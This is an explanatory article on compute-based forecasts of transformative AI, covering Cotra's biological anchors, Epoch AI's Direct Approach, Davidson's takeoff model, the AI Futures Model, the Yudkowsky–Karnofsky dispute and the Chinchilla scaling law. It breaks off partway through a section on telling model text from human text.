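# Compute-based forecasts of transformative AI: how they are built and whether they are statistical models

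## What a compute-based forecast consists of

A compute-based forecast of transformative AI is an estimate of when developers will have enough computation to train an AI system that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would take, projects how much will be available to the largest training run in each coming year, and calculates how likely it is that the available amount will be enough by that year. In the best-known example, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra estimated the required computation by analogy with the human brain and its evolution. Several groups have since built models that also compare required and available computation but estimate them differently.

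Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects. In the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Filan 2021), Cotra defines it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* puts her threshold at gross world product growing by roughly 20 to 30% a year. Cotra deliberately left open whether the AI is one program or many and whether it can do everything a human can, and she admitted that this makes the definition less concrete. When she needs to make numerical estimates, she pictures a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would bring about this faster growth.

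Later models forecast somewhat different developments. The research organisation Epoch AI built a successor in 2023, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which concerns AI that would bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution "if deployed widely". Its builders have in mind tasks such as scientific research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts a series of milestones, beginning with an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Two forecasts may therefore give different dates because they concern different developments.

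### Requirement and supply

Forecasters count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP per second measures speed, so a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Training compute is the total FLOP used in a training run. For Google's language model PaLM, it was about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's visual guide to Cotra's report.

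AI also needs data, ideas and people, but these forecasts focus on compute partly because it has a unit, which "data" and "algorithms" lack. The guide from Epoch AI also gives reasons to think that compute is the scarce ingredient. Researchers had proposed many of the successful deep-learning methods decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. When the guide appeared in 2022, training compute had grown by a factor of about 10 billion since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold since 2012. Models' performance also improves in a regular way as their training compute increases. The guide still lists whether compute will remain the bottleneck as an open question about the whole approach.

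Write R for the requirement, the number of FLOP that would suffice to train TAI, and S(t) for the supply, the number available to the largest training run in year t. In the simplest version supply grows by a constant factor g each year from a starting value S₀:

S(t) = S₀ × g^t

Nobody knows R, so the forecaster gives it a probability distribution. The forecast for year t is the share of that distribution which lies at or below the supply:

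P(R ≤ S(t))

As an invented example, suppose a forecaster's best guess for R is 10^30 FLOP, with a bell curve of uncertainty on the logarithmic scale and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). About two thirds of the probability then lies between 10^27 and 10^33. Suppose also that supply starts at 10^26 and grows tenfold every two years. After eight years it reaches 10^30 and the forecast is 50%. After fourteen years it reaches 10^33 and the forecast is 84%. The forecast is already 9% at the start, when no TAI exists, and any serious model has to correct for this.

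Cotra's actual distribution is far wider than this one. She told Filan that it spans about 22 orders of magnitude. If the probability were spread evenly over that range, a tenfold increase in the supply of compute would add only four or five percentage points to the forecast.

### Effective compute

Besides hardware and money, the supply side of a forecast includes algorithmic progress, as researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Forecasters account for this by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year.

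Epoch AI writes the supply as a product of three terms: the dollars spent on the training run, the FLOP that a dollar buys, and the efficiency multiplier. For 2023 the model assumes about $61 million for the largest run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which gives about 2.4 × 10^25 physical FLOP. If somebody finds a training method a few years later that is twice as efficient, the same number of physical FLOP counts as 4.9 × 10^25 effective FLOP, because it achieves what would have taken twice the computation in 2023.

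A modeller can instead apply the gain to the requirement, halving it and holding supply at its physical value, and the comparison comes out the same. Every value of R assumes the algorithms of a stated year. Cotra's is for the methods of 2020 and Epoch's for those of 2023, so comparing them without converting them to the same year is a mistake.

The constant growth factor is also a simplification. Spending on training cannot outgrow the world economy for long, and Epoch's model caps it at a small share of world output. The model also caps the gains from specialised hardware and better algorithms. These caps make S(t) grow more slowly in later years.

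### Where the method comes from

Compute-based forecasts are older than deep learning. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, which detects about a million edges or motions ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so he estimated that the retina's work was equivalent to 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS for human behaviour as a whole. He thought this number mattered because AI performance had tended to improve at the pace at which researchers got faster machines (Moravec 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain*). The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 10^16 calculations per second and extrapolated the price of computing to predict that this speed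 would cost $1,000 by around 2023 (*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*).

Moravec and Kurzweil compared the speeds of computers and brains. They asked when a computer could run something like a brain, not when anyone would know what program to run on it. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil said that whether we would have the software was the more controversial point. Cotra told Filan she thought forecasts of this type landed between 2010 and 2030 because they underestimated the computation needed to find the program. Her own contribution was to estimate that computation. Training is the search for the program, so her requirement is the total FLOP for all of training rather than a speed. Her median date for the compute becoming affordable was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a retrospective on the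 blog Astral Codex Ten, calls her report the landmark timelines forecast of the early 2020s and adds that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

Epoch's Direct Approach (2023) estimates the compute required for transformative AI from a scaling law instead of from the human brain. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data. With the default settings, the median forecast for transformative AI is 2029.

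Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, also from 2023, returned to Cotra's way of setting the requirement but changed how supply is modeled. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, he divided AI research and development into many tasks and had AI take them over one after another, from 20% to all of them, with each step speeding up progress toward the next. Epoch's GATE later used the same approach. In these models S(t) depends on R, because a lower requirement lets AI start helping with research sooner, which makes supply grow faster. Davidson's original settings gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

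The AI Futures Model of December 2025 keeps the feedback from automated research but bases its requirement on the performance of current systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a skilled human would need for them. The model's builders extrapolate these measurements to the level at which they expect AI to automate coding fully. They argue that benchmark trends are now better evidence about the requirement than comparisons with the brain.

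### Priors, data and simulation

A compute-based forecast produces a curve that plots probability against years. Whether to trust the curve depends a good deal on how the forecaster arrived at it. Explaining this requires some vocabulary from statistics, which we can introduce with the example of a gardener who has an old packet of seeds.

The packet is either fresh, in which case 90% of the seeds germinate, or stale, in which case 50% do. Going by the state of the shed, the gardener thinks there is a 30% chance that it is fresh. That is the *prior*: a probability distribution over the unknown before the evidence in question comes in. She plants ten seeds as a test and eight come up. If the packet is fresh, the probability of exactly eight out of ten is 19.4%. If it is stale, it is 4.4%. Those two numbers are the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data for each possible value of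 the unknown. Multiply each by its prior:

- fresh: 0.30 × 0.194 = 0.058
- stale: 0.70 × 0.044 = 0.031

Dividing each product by their sum makes the results add up to one, and gives a 65% probability that the packet is fresh and a 35% probability that it is stale. These probabilities are the *posterior*. The test has raised the gardener's probability that the packet is fresh from 30% to 65%, and anyone who disagrees with her starting probability can substitute their own and redo the calculation with the same likelihood.

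Now suppose that she never plants the test seeds and wants to know how many seedlings to expect from a bed of 200. She can still get a probability curve by having a computer pick "fresh" 30% of the time and "stale" 70% of the time, simulate the bed, and repeat this 100,000 times. The resulting chart has a tall hump near 100 seedlings and a smaller one near 180. It accurately shows what her opinion about the packet implies for the bed, but it uses no data from these seeds. If she ran the simulation ten million times, the humps would be smoother, but she would know no more about the packet.

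If she had planted the test seeds and simulated from the posterior, the chart would have the same two humps in the same places, with their heights roughly swapped. Someone who sees only one of the charts can't tell whether there was a test.

The compute-based models mostly work like the gardener's simulation. Epoch AI draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, runs the formula forward year by year, and repeats this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The probability of TAI by a given year is the percentage of runs in which supply has exceeded the requirement by then. The inputs come from a mix of sources. Epoch took the basic rate of algorithmic progress from an estimate of past efficiency gains in computer vision, and several other distributions from an internal poll. Cotra describes her distributions for training FLOP as subjective. According to the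 builders of the AI Futures Model, only some of its parameter values are grounded in empirical data, and "the rest are intuitive guesses".

Fitting one input to data does not make the final curve a fitted one. Even a very careful measurement of the growth of computing power, combined with a guess about the requirement, can produce a date about as uncertain as the guess. The distinction between fitted and guessed is not perfectly sharp in practice. Epoch adjusts its estimate of the requirement using one observation, that training runs of around 10^25 FLOP have not produced TAI, and Cotra also shifts probability away from the lowest values. People disagree about whether such steps are enough to call a model Bayesian.

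### Affordable compute is not yet TAI

P(R ≤ S(t)) is the probability that somebody could pay for the computation. The existence of a transformative system is a further event, and the effect on economic growth that the definition of TAI refers to comes later still.

Cotra says explicitly that she uses the date when a transformative model becomes affordable as a proxy for when transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that it could arrive earlier if developers combine many specialised models, or write part of the system by hand, before anyone can afford a single model that is transformative by itself. It could arrive later if the compute is available but suitable data and training environments are not. Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, adds in *Forecasting transformative AI*, his summary of the report for lay readers, that a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments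 and find a way to give the AI a huge number of tries at the task that matters, which could be prohibitively hard for something like original scientific research. On balance, he still thought the method was more likely to give a date that is too late than too early, because someone may find a much cheaper approach than brute-force training.

Cotra guessed that the gap is considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside the model. That is a loose bound, because the model's estimate of the compute requirement spans 22 orders of magnitude. There is a little evidence from people who have given both a model-based date and a direct forecast. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* ran Cotra's model on forecasts of hardware prices and other inputs from participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting exercise held in 2022. The resulting dates were earlier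 than the dates the same participants gave for TAI when asked directly. They may have expected delays after the compute arrives, or they may not have believed Cotra's estimate of the requirement, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations. Eli Lifland, one of the builders of the AI Futures Model, also gave a later date than his model did. With his own settings, the model's median was late 2030, and he moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it leaves out.

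## Setting the compute requirement from biology

The human brain is the one working example of a system that can do research and hold a job, but a training run can be compared with more than one biological quantity. Cotra did not think any of them was clearly the right one, so she made six estimates, which she calls anchors, and gave each a probability of being roughly correct. All six assume that researchers have two to five years to work out the design.

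### How much a brain computes

Most of the anchors need an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Cotra took hers from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. He gives a probability of less than 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP per second is necessary.

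Carlsmith explains the arithmetic in a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). The method he trusts most counts the signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 connections, called synapses. He thinks a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. In simple models, working out what one signal does to the receiving neuron takes about one FLOP. He allows up to 100 in case the models leave something out, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Computing whether each neuron fires takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP per second per neuron, which comes to the same range for 10^11 neurons. He guesses that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals don't add much.

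Carlsmith also estimated the brain's compute in FLOP per second by other methods. Scaling Moravec's old figure for the retina up to the whole brain gives 10^12 to 10^15, while scaling up from newer neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire gives 10^16 to 10^20. Comparing image classifiers with the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, but this depends on two inputs that he calls "very made-up". The physical limit on how many bits a computer can erase with the brain's 20 watts works out to about 7 × 10^21. He doesn't treat this as a firm ceiling, because the brain may not work by anything like FLOP.

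Cotra told Filan that the usual objection is that the brain is too impressive to use so little computation, so there must be more somewhere. The inside of the neuron is an obvious place to look. But the brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so processing inside a neuron would have to take more than a thousand times as much computation as a synapse to dominate the total. That is possible. Carlsmith mentions one very detailed neural network model of a single neuron that would put the brain near 10^21 FLOP/s if every neuron needed that much detail.

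Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower. He also warns that the experts he was able to talk to may have leaned toward low figures.

### A lifetime of learning

The crudest way to turn the brain's computing speed into a training compute requirement is to multiply it by the time a person spends growing up. Cotra takes a billion seconds, about 32 years, as the time from infancy to peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in that time. This is only about ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its program for playing the video game StarCraft.

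She then multiplies by about 1,000, a factor she admits is somewhat arbitrary. Machine learning needs much more experience than people do. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 human lifetimes of play, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, yet neither was close to transformative. Human artefacts also tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts, and babies may be born with expectations about faces or language that a model would have to learn.

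This gives a median of 10^27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side. A good part of the distribution lies at levels that developers had already reached or could easily have paid for. Cotra removes most of this part, about 30% of the anchor's probability, which raises the median to 10^28 FLOP.

She still finds the lifetime anchor hard to believe. If it were right, some company could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and none had. It would hold only if a model much smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers found a way for a large model to learn from far less data. A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* prefers this anchor, arguing that learning within a lifetime is a much better analogy for training a model, and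 would also start from Carlsmith's speed.

### All of evolution

The evolution anchor counts the computation in the long evolutionary search that produced a baby's brain. According to Cotra, animals with neurons go back about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She multiplies this by the total FLOP that all the nervous systems alive in an average second performed.

Her estimate of that number comes from nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she gives each worm 10^4 FLOP per second. With 10^21 worms the total is 10^25 FLOP per second, and over the whole period:

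10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra treats the average ancestor as a nematode because the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same over the 600 million years, and for most of that time there were no large brains. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the nematodes, but there have been that many humans for only a few decades.

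Cotra keeps the evolution anchor's median at 10^41 FLOP, again with a spread of about five orders of magnitude, but with the longer tail now on the low side. She could have argued for a lower median, because natural populations are far larger than an efficient search would need, and because an engineer could design tests that depend less on luck than animals' survival does. She calls leaving the figure unchanged "an easy fudge" to make up for things she may have left out, such as the chemistry inside the cells of early animals.

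The evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP covers only nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the objection that a developer repeating evolution would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in. This weakens the case for treating the anchor as an upper bound, as readers have done on the reasoning that whatever compute evolution used must be enough. Ignoring the environment is reasonable for the other anchors, because storing text or running an Atari game takes few resources compared with running the model, but it is much harder to justify for evolution.

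Simulating the environment is a bigger problem for worms, because almost any simulation of a worm's surroundings would take more compute than its nervous system, which needs 10^4 FLOP per second. Suppose that the soil, food and predators around each worm took 10^9 FLOP per second, about a hundred-thousandth of what a $10,000 graphics chip delivered in 2020. The total would then be 10^46 FLOP instead of 10^41. A developer would look for an environment that takes less compute, but then the argument that the compute evolution used must be enough no longer applies. Cotra's claim is narrower than the one her readers make, because it assumes suitable data and environments. Under that assumption, she thinks it about 90% likely that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough.

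Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* recalculates the anchor for people who rely on it as the most conservative case. The total is a simple product, so changing an input by some factor changes the total by the same factor. For example, assuming 10^22 nematodes instead of 10^21 would give 10^42 FLOP. Such a change matters to somebody who wants an upper bound, but it hardly affects Cotra's median date, because the anchor has only a tenth of the weight and already requires far more compute than anybody could afford for decades.

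### A neural network the size of a brain

Most of the weight is on the three neural network anchors. Each starts with a guess, based on the brain, at how big a transformative model would be, then uses experience with machine learning to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model of that size.

A transformative model could probably be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten. But what people build tends to be worse than what evolution builds. Cotra's example to Filan is the camera, which has fewer megapixels than the eye and is bulkier and more expensive to make. She thought the designs of 2020 might be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. Combining the two adjustments, she guessed that the model would be ten times as large as the brain, at 10^16 FLOP per *subjective second*. A subjective second is the time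 in which a model handles as much information as a person does in one second, so for a language model it is the time it takes to read three or four words. This unit is used so that a model doesn't seem more brain-like just because it runs faster.

Cotra next estimates the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra thinks that a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She picks a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She estimates the amount of training data with a scaling law, in which the number of data points grows with the number of parameters raised to a power slightly below one.

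One more quantity is necessary because data points are not all the same size. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately whether it was right, while a model that runs a company may have to wait for years. Cotra calls this wait the *horizon length*. More exactly, it is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Her formula is:

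Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points, each one horizon long. In a worked example, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

Here is the calculation for a horizon of 8.8 hours, the middle of her medium range:

- F = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second
- P = 3 × 10^14 parameters
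- data points: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter
- H = 8.8 hours ≈ 3.2 × 10^4 subjective seconds
- total: 10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's median for the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10^34, about seven times lower. She simulated the whole distribution of each input, and when those distributions are skewed, the median of the result can differ from the product of the central values. The same calculation gives 2 × 10^32 for a horizon of 32 seconds, the middle of the short range (her median is 10^31), and 2 × 10^38 for a horizon of one year, the middle of the long range (her median is 10^38).

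Of these inputs, horizon length can change the total the most. It ranges from one second to a billion seconds in Cotra's model, and the total is proportional to it, so it can change the total by nine orders of magnitude. The speed of the brain comes second, and it enters the formula twice, because a faster brain implies a model that takes more compute to run and also has more parameters, so it needs more data. Ten times the speed multiplies the total by about 60, and going from one end of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to the other changes it by about seven orders of magnitude. The ratio of FLOP to parameters, which Cotra thinks could vary by a factor of 10,000, can change the total by about three orders of magnitude.

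The exponent α is harder to judge. One reader took *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* to argue that it could lie anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.6. That range would change the answer by 19 orders of magnitude if K stayed fixed, but K has to change with α so that the curve still fits the models people have trained. The largest of those in 2020 had around 10^11 parameters. Between there and 3 × 10^14 parameters, the same range of exponents changes the answer by four or five orders of magnitude, which is a lot for a number that is supposed to come from data.

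### How long the horizon is

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. Even after reading a hundred lifetimes' worth of text, GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. A transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as quickly as people do, and she doubts that researchers will hand-write a training algorithm that efficient. She expects them to use ordinary training to produce a model that has its own, better way of learning, which is called *meta-learning*. Evolution did something similar with animals, and each round of selection for better learners took a full generation. Those generations probably lasted months or years, so she uses that as her default horizon.

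The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. A person can often judge a piece of work without waiting for its consequences, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A model might learn to take short steps of reasoning and string them together into a long plan. Or it might need to learn only a few simple things over long periods. OpenAI's Dota 2 program had a horizon of about two minutes, while a game takes about twenty, yet it beat human players. It was so good at fast combat that its mediocre strategy didn't matter much.

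A real training run would mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra illustrates this with ten horizon lengths, from one second to a billion seconds, each ten times as long as the one before. A fixed share of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next, and so on, with the longest horizon getting whatever is left. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows what the share would be for a transformative model, and Cotra says that different intuitions about it are an important reason the people she talked to disagree about dates.

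She therefore splits the nine orders of magnitude into three equal parts, one for each neural network anchor. The short range goes up to 17 minutes, the medium range from there to about 12 days, and the long range from there to 32 years. (Her text gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range, but this fits neither the range's stated width nor its median of one year.) Within each range she gives every factor of ten the same probability.

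### The genome as a size limit

The genome anchor uses the same formula with far fewer parameters. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. Cotra sets P at 7.5 × 10^8, one parameter per byte, with three orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. F stays at 10^16. The horizon is long, between 1 and 32 years, because the training is meant to resemble evolution's search. Her median is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, far less than for the long-horizon neural network, because the genome anchor has so many fewer parameters to train.

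One reading of the anchor is that researchers would build a network with so few parameters, which Cotra thinks is unlikely. The network would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter each subjective second, whereas the designs of 2020 performed between 1 and 100 per parameter on each pass. To build it, researchers would have to know a great deal about how genes produce brains or invent something equally good. Cotra is more sympathetic to using the genome as a hint about how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

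Cotra also tests the genome anchor by considering a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person, which makes the horizon about an hour. She guesses that such a model would be somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, with at least 3 × 10^9 parameters. By the ordinary formula, training it would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices, so it is unsurprising that nobody had done it. But a mouse genome is about the same size as a human one. If only the genome's 7.5 × 10^8 parameters counted, and each needed about one data point, training would cost between $2 million and $3 million. Many laboratories could have afforded that, and several had tried to build such systems, but none had succeeded. Cotra counts this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

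### The weights

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, after comparing how plausible each anchor seemed.

| Anchor | Calculation | Median (FLOP) | Main sources of spread | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | brain speed × 32 years × about 1,000 | 10^28 | the factor of 1,000 (standard deviation of five orders of magnitude) | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | F × H × K × P^α | 10^31 | H from 1 second to 17 minutes; F | 20% |
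| Neural network, medium horizon | the same | 3 × 10^34 | H from 17 minutes to 12 days; F | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | the same | 10^38 | H from 12 days to 32 years; F | 15% |
| Genome | the same, with P from the genome | 3 × 10^33 | H from 1 to 32 years; P; F | 10% |
| Evolution | 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second | 10^41 | efficiency compared with evolution (standard deviation of five orders of magnitude) | 10% |
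| None of them | more than any anchor predicts | none | none | 10% |

These figures are from the report itself, which is safer to rely on than summaries of it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* swaps two of the figures, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors* lists five anchors instead of six. When Cotra posted the report for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

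She starts her weighting from the long-horizon anchor, which she considers a cautious default. It assumes a model somewhat bigger than the brain, ordinary architectures and no shortcuts for teaching long-term skills. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the computation this anchor requires, or less, would be enough. Most of that 80% goes to anchors that require less computation, because she expects at least some of the shortcuts to work. She gives the medium-horizon anchor the largest share because she thought the shortcuts could plausibly shorten a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude.

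The last row is for the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Cotra keeps this at 10%, partly because machine learning had already done much better than evolution at some things animals evolved to do. AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution. If machine learning were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, something like a tiny jellyfish. She adds that 10^41 FLOP is almost twenty orders of magnitude more than anybody could reasonably afford in 2020, and that she doesn't see how an expert could be confident that a run that large would fail. She could accept 25% for this row but not 50%. When she combines the anchors into a single distribution, she assumes that if all six are too low, TAI will not arrive this century.

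### Whether biological quantities are relevant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021) that the whole approach is mistaken. He compares it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, which is roughly the power the brain uses. Nobody would make that prediction, because brains and computers do very different things with their power. Yudkowsky thinks the same objection applies to computation, because the amount a system needs depends on its algorithm, and engineers will not use the brain's algorithm. He concludes that the computation used by a brain, or by worms over a billion years of evolution, has no causal connection with the amount engineers will need.

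Converting brain FLOP to machine FLOP requires an exchange rate, and to know that rate you would have to know how the machine will work. If you knew that, you could estimate the machine's requirement directly, without using the brain. Making the distributions very wide doesn't solve the problem, because their centre still comes from the brain. Every new method would also change the rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a review of the dispute, Yudkowsky expects new methods on balance to make AI come sooner.

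According to the same review, he did suggest an anchor of his own, with some embarrassment. He thought the right comparison for training lay somewhere between evolution, where blind chance eventually finds something good, and a human childhood, where an intelligent learner gets as much as it can from its experience. He thought new methods would move AI from the first toward the second. Cotra's unadjusted figures for the two are 10^41 and 10^24 FLOP. That range is so wide that hardly anybody could disagree with it, which somewhat supports his view that biology doesn't tell us much.

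Holden Karnofsky replied a few weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing mainly that Yudkowsky attacks assumptions about how TAI will be developed that the report explicitly does not make. Cotra estimates how much computation would be enough if developers used brute force. She doesn't claim that they will copy the brain or need that much computation, and a method that needed less would only bring the date forward. She told Filan that a model that could do everything a remote worker does would be sufficient for transformative effects but not quite necessary. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on Cold Takes, Karnofsky says he accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out but still finds the method useful because he reads it as a bound.

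Karnofsky is right about what the report assumes. An estimate of how much compute is enough doesn't need the causal link that Yudkowsky finds missing, and biology supplies only part of the calculation for the neural network anchors. But his reply doesn't strengthen the case for the report's conversion from biology to compute. The assumption that the model must be ten times as large as the brain comes from comparisons with cameras and solar panels, and the total compute grows almost with the square of the model's size. The long horizon also has a biological source, since Cotra takes it from the length of animal generations, and horizon length affects the answer more than any other input. The lifetime and evolution anchors, which together have 15% of the weight, are the least well supported because each estimate is just a biological quantity multiplied by a guess.

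One commenter on *Is it a coincidence that GPT-3 requires roughly the same* thinks that biological anchors have so far been "a pretty good guide" to progress in machine learning, compared with what one might have expected. Another says that estimates spanning 15 orders of magnitude will agree with almost anything, and points out for scale that an elephant weighs less than six orders of magnitude more than a chicken.

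### Whether current architectures lack something

One could also accept the comparison with the brain but doubt that size is what separates it from an artificial network. The brain may have some mechanism that current architectures lack. If a network needs that mechanism, no amount of size or computation would be enough with 2020 algorithms, so the requirement defined in terms of them would not exist. Cotra told Filan that she had met people with similar views, who thought that deep learning couldn't get all the way to human-level AI and that it might take another 70 years.

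Cotra considers the most obvious candidate for the missing mechanism, the ability to learn new skills quickly. She grants that the models of 2020 hadn't clearly shown this ability. But if her framework is right, those models should have been much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, so they may have failed just because they were too small and their horizons were too short. This is a reasonable answer, but small models would fail in the same way if a mechanism were missing.

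They differ in her video-game example. If nothing is missing, a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP on suitable games should produce a model that masters a new game as fast as a person does. Epoch's successor model assumes that the largest run of 2023 was slightly bigger than this, but she described a run on games, not text.

She also considers the possibility that the right parameter settings exist in a large enough network but training never finds them because it gets stuck on poor solutions. She replies that simple training methods had already produced a wide variety of useful behaviour, including language, and that she saw no strong reason to expect them to stop working.

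A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* argues that Cotra's framework leaves room for doubts of this sort. Somebody who thinks data is the real bottleneck can move most of the probability toward very high requirements and put in their own trend for how fast data collection improves. The commenter concedes that this would make the model harder to use and its results more boring. Similarly, somebody who believes in a missing mechanism can raise the 10% in the last row of the table as far as they like, but the model cannot predict when that mechanism will be discovered.

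## Setting the compute requirement from scaling laws and from current AI performance

A forecaster who distrusts the comparison with the brain can start from AI systems that already exist. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) describes Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which starts from the rate at which language models' errors shrink as developers train them with more compute. Barnett and Besiroglu object to biological anchors partly because such a forecast covers only the arrival of human-level AI, so nobody can test it against earlier systems. Tom Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model are based instead on the work AI can already do and an estimate of how much more compute it would take to do the rest.

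### What the scaling law measures

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Its *loss* is the average surprise of the tokens that do come next, where the surprise of a token that was given probability p is −ln p. The surprise is 0 if the model gave the token 100%, 0.69 if it gave 50% and 4.6 if it gave 1%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

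L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI uses central values of A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The term with N shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the term with D shrinks as the model is trained on more data. The irreducible loss, E, doesn't depend on the size of the model or dataset, because human writing is partly unpredictable and even a perfect predictor couldn't be sure how somebody will finish a sentence.

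Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. For any amount of compute, one split between model size and training data gives the lowest loss, so the formula converts compute into loss. This conversion is the part of the Direct Approach that comes from empirical data. But knowing that a model has a loss of, say, 1.8 isn't enough to judge whether it can do a chemist's job, so Barnett and Besiroglu needed a way to interpret the loss.

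### Telling a model's text from a person's

They found one in information theory. A model's loss is the unpredictability of the text itself plus a penalty for the difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Statisticians call the penalty the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If E is the unpredictability of human text, everything above E is KL divergence:

KL = L − E = A/N^α + B/D^β

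The KL divergence also determines how quickly a judge could tell the model's writing from a person's. Suppose the judge knows exactly how probable each token is in both kinds of writing, and reads a text that is equally likely to be either. Each time she meets a token that is twice as probable in human writing as in the model's, the odds that a person wrote the text double, as in the gardener's calculation with seeds. If a person did write it, the logarithm of those odds grows with each token by the KL divergence per token, on average.

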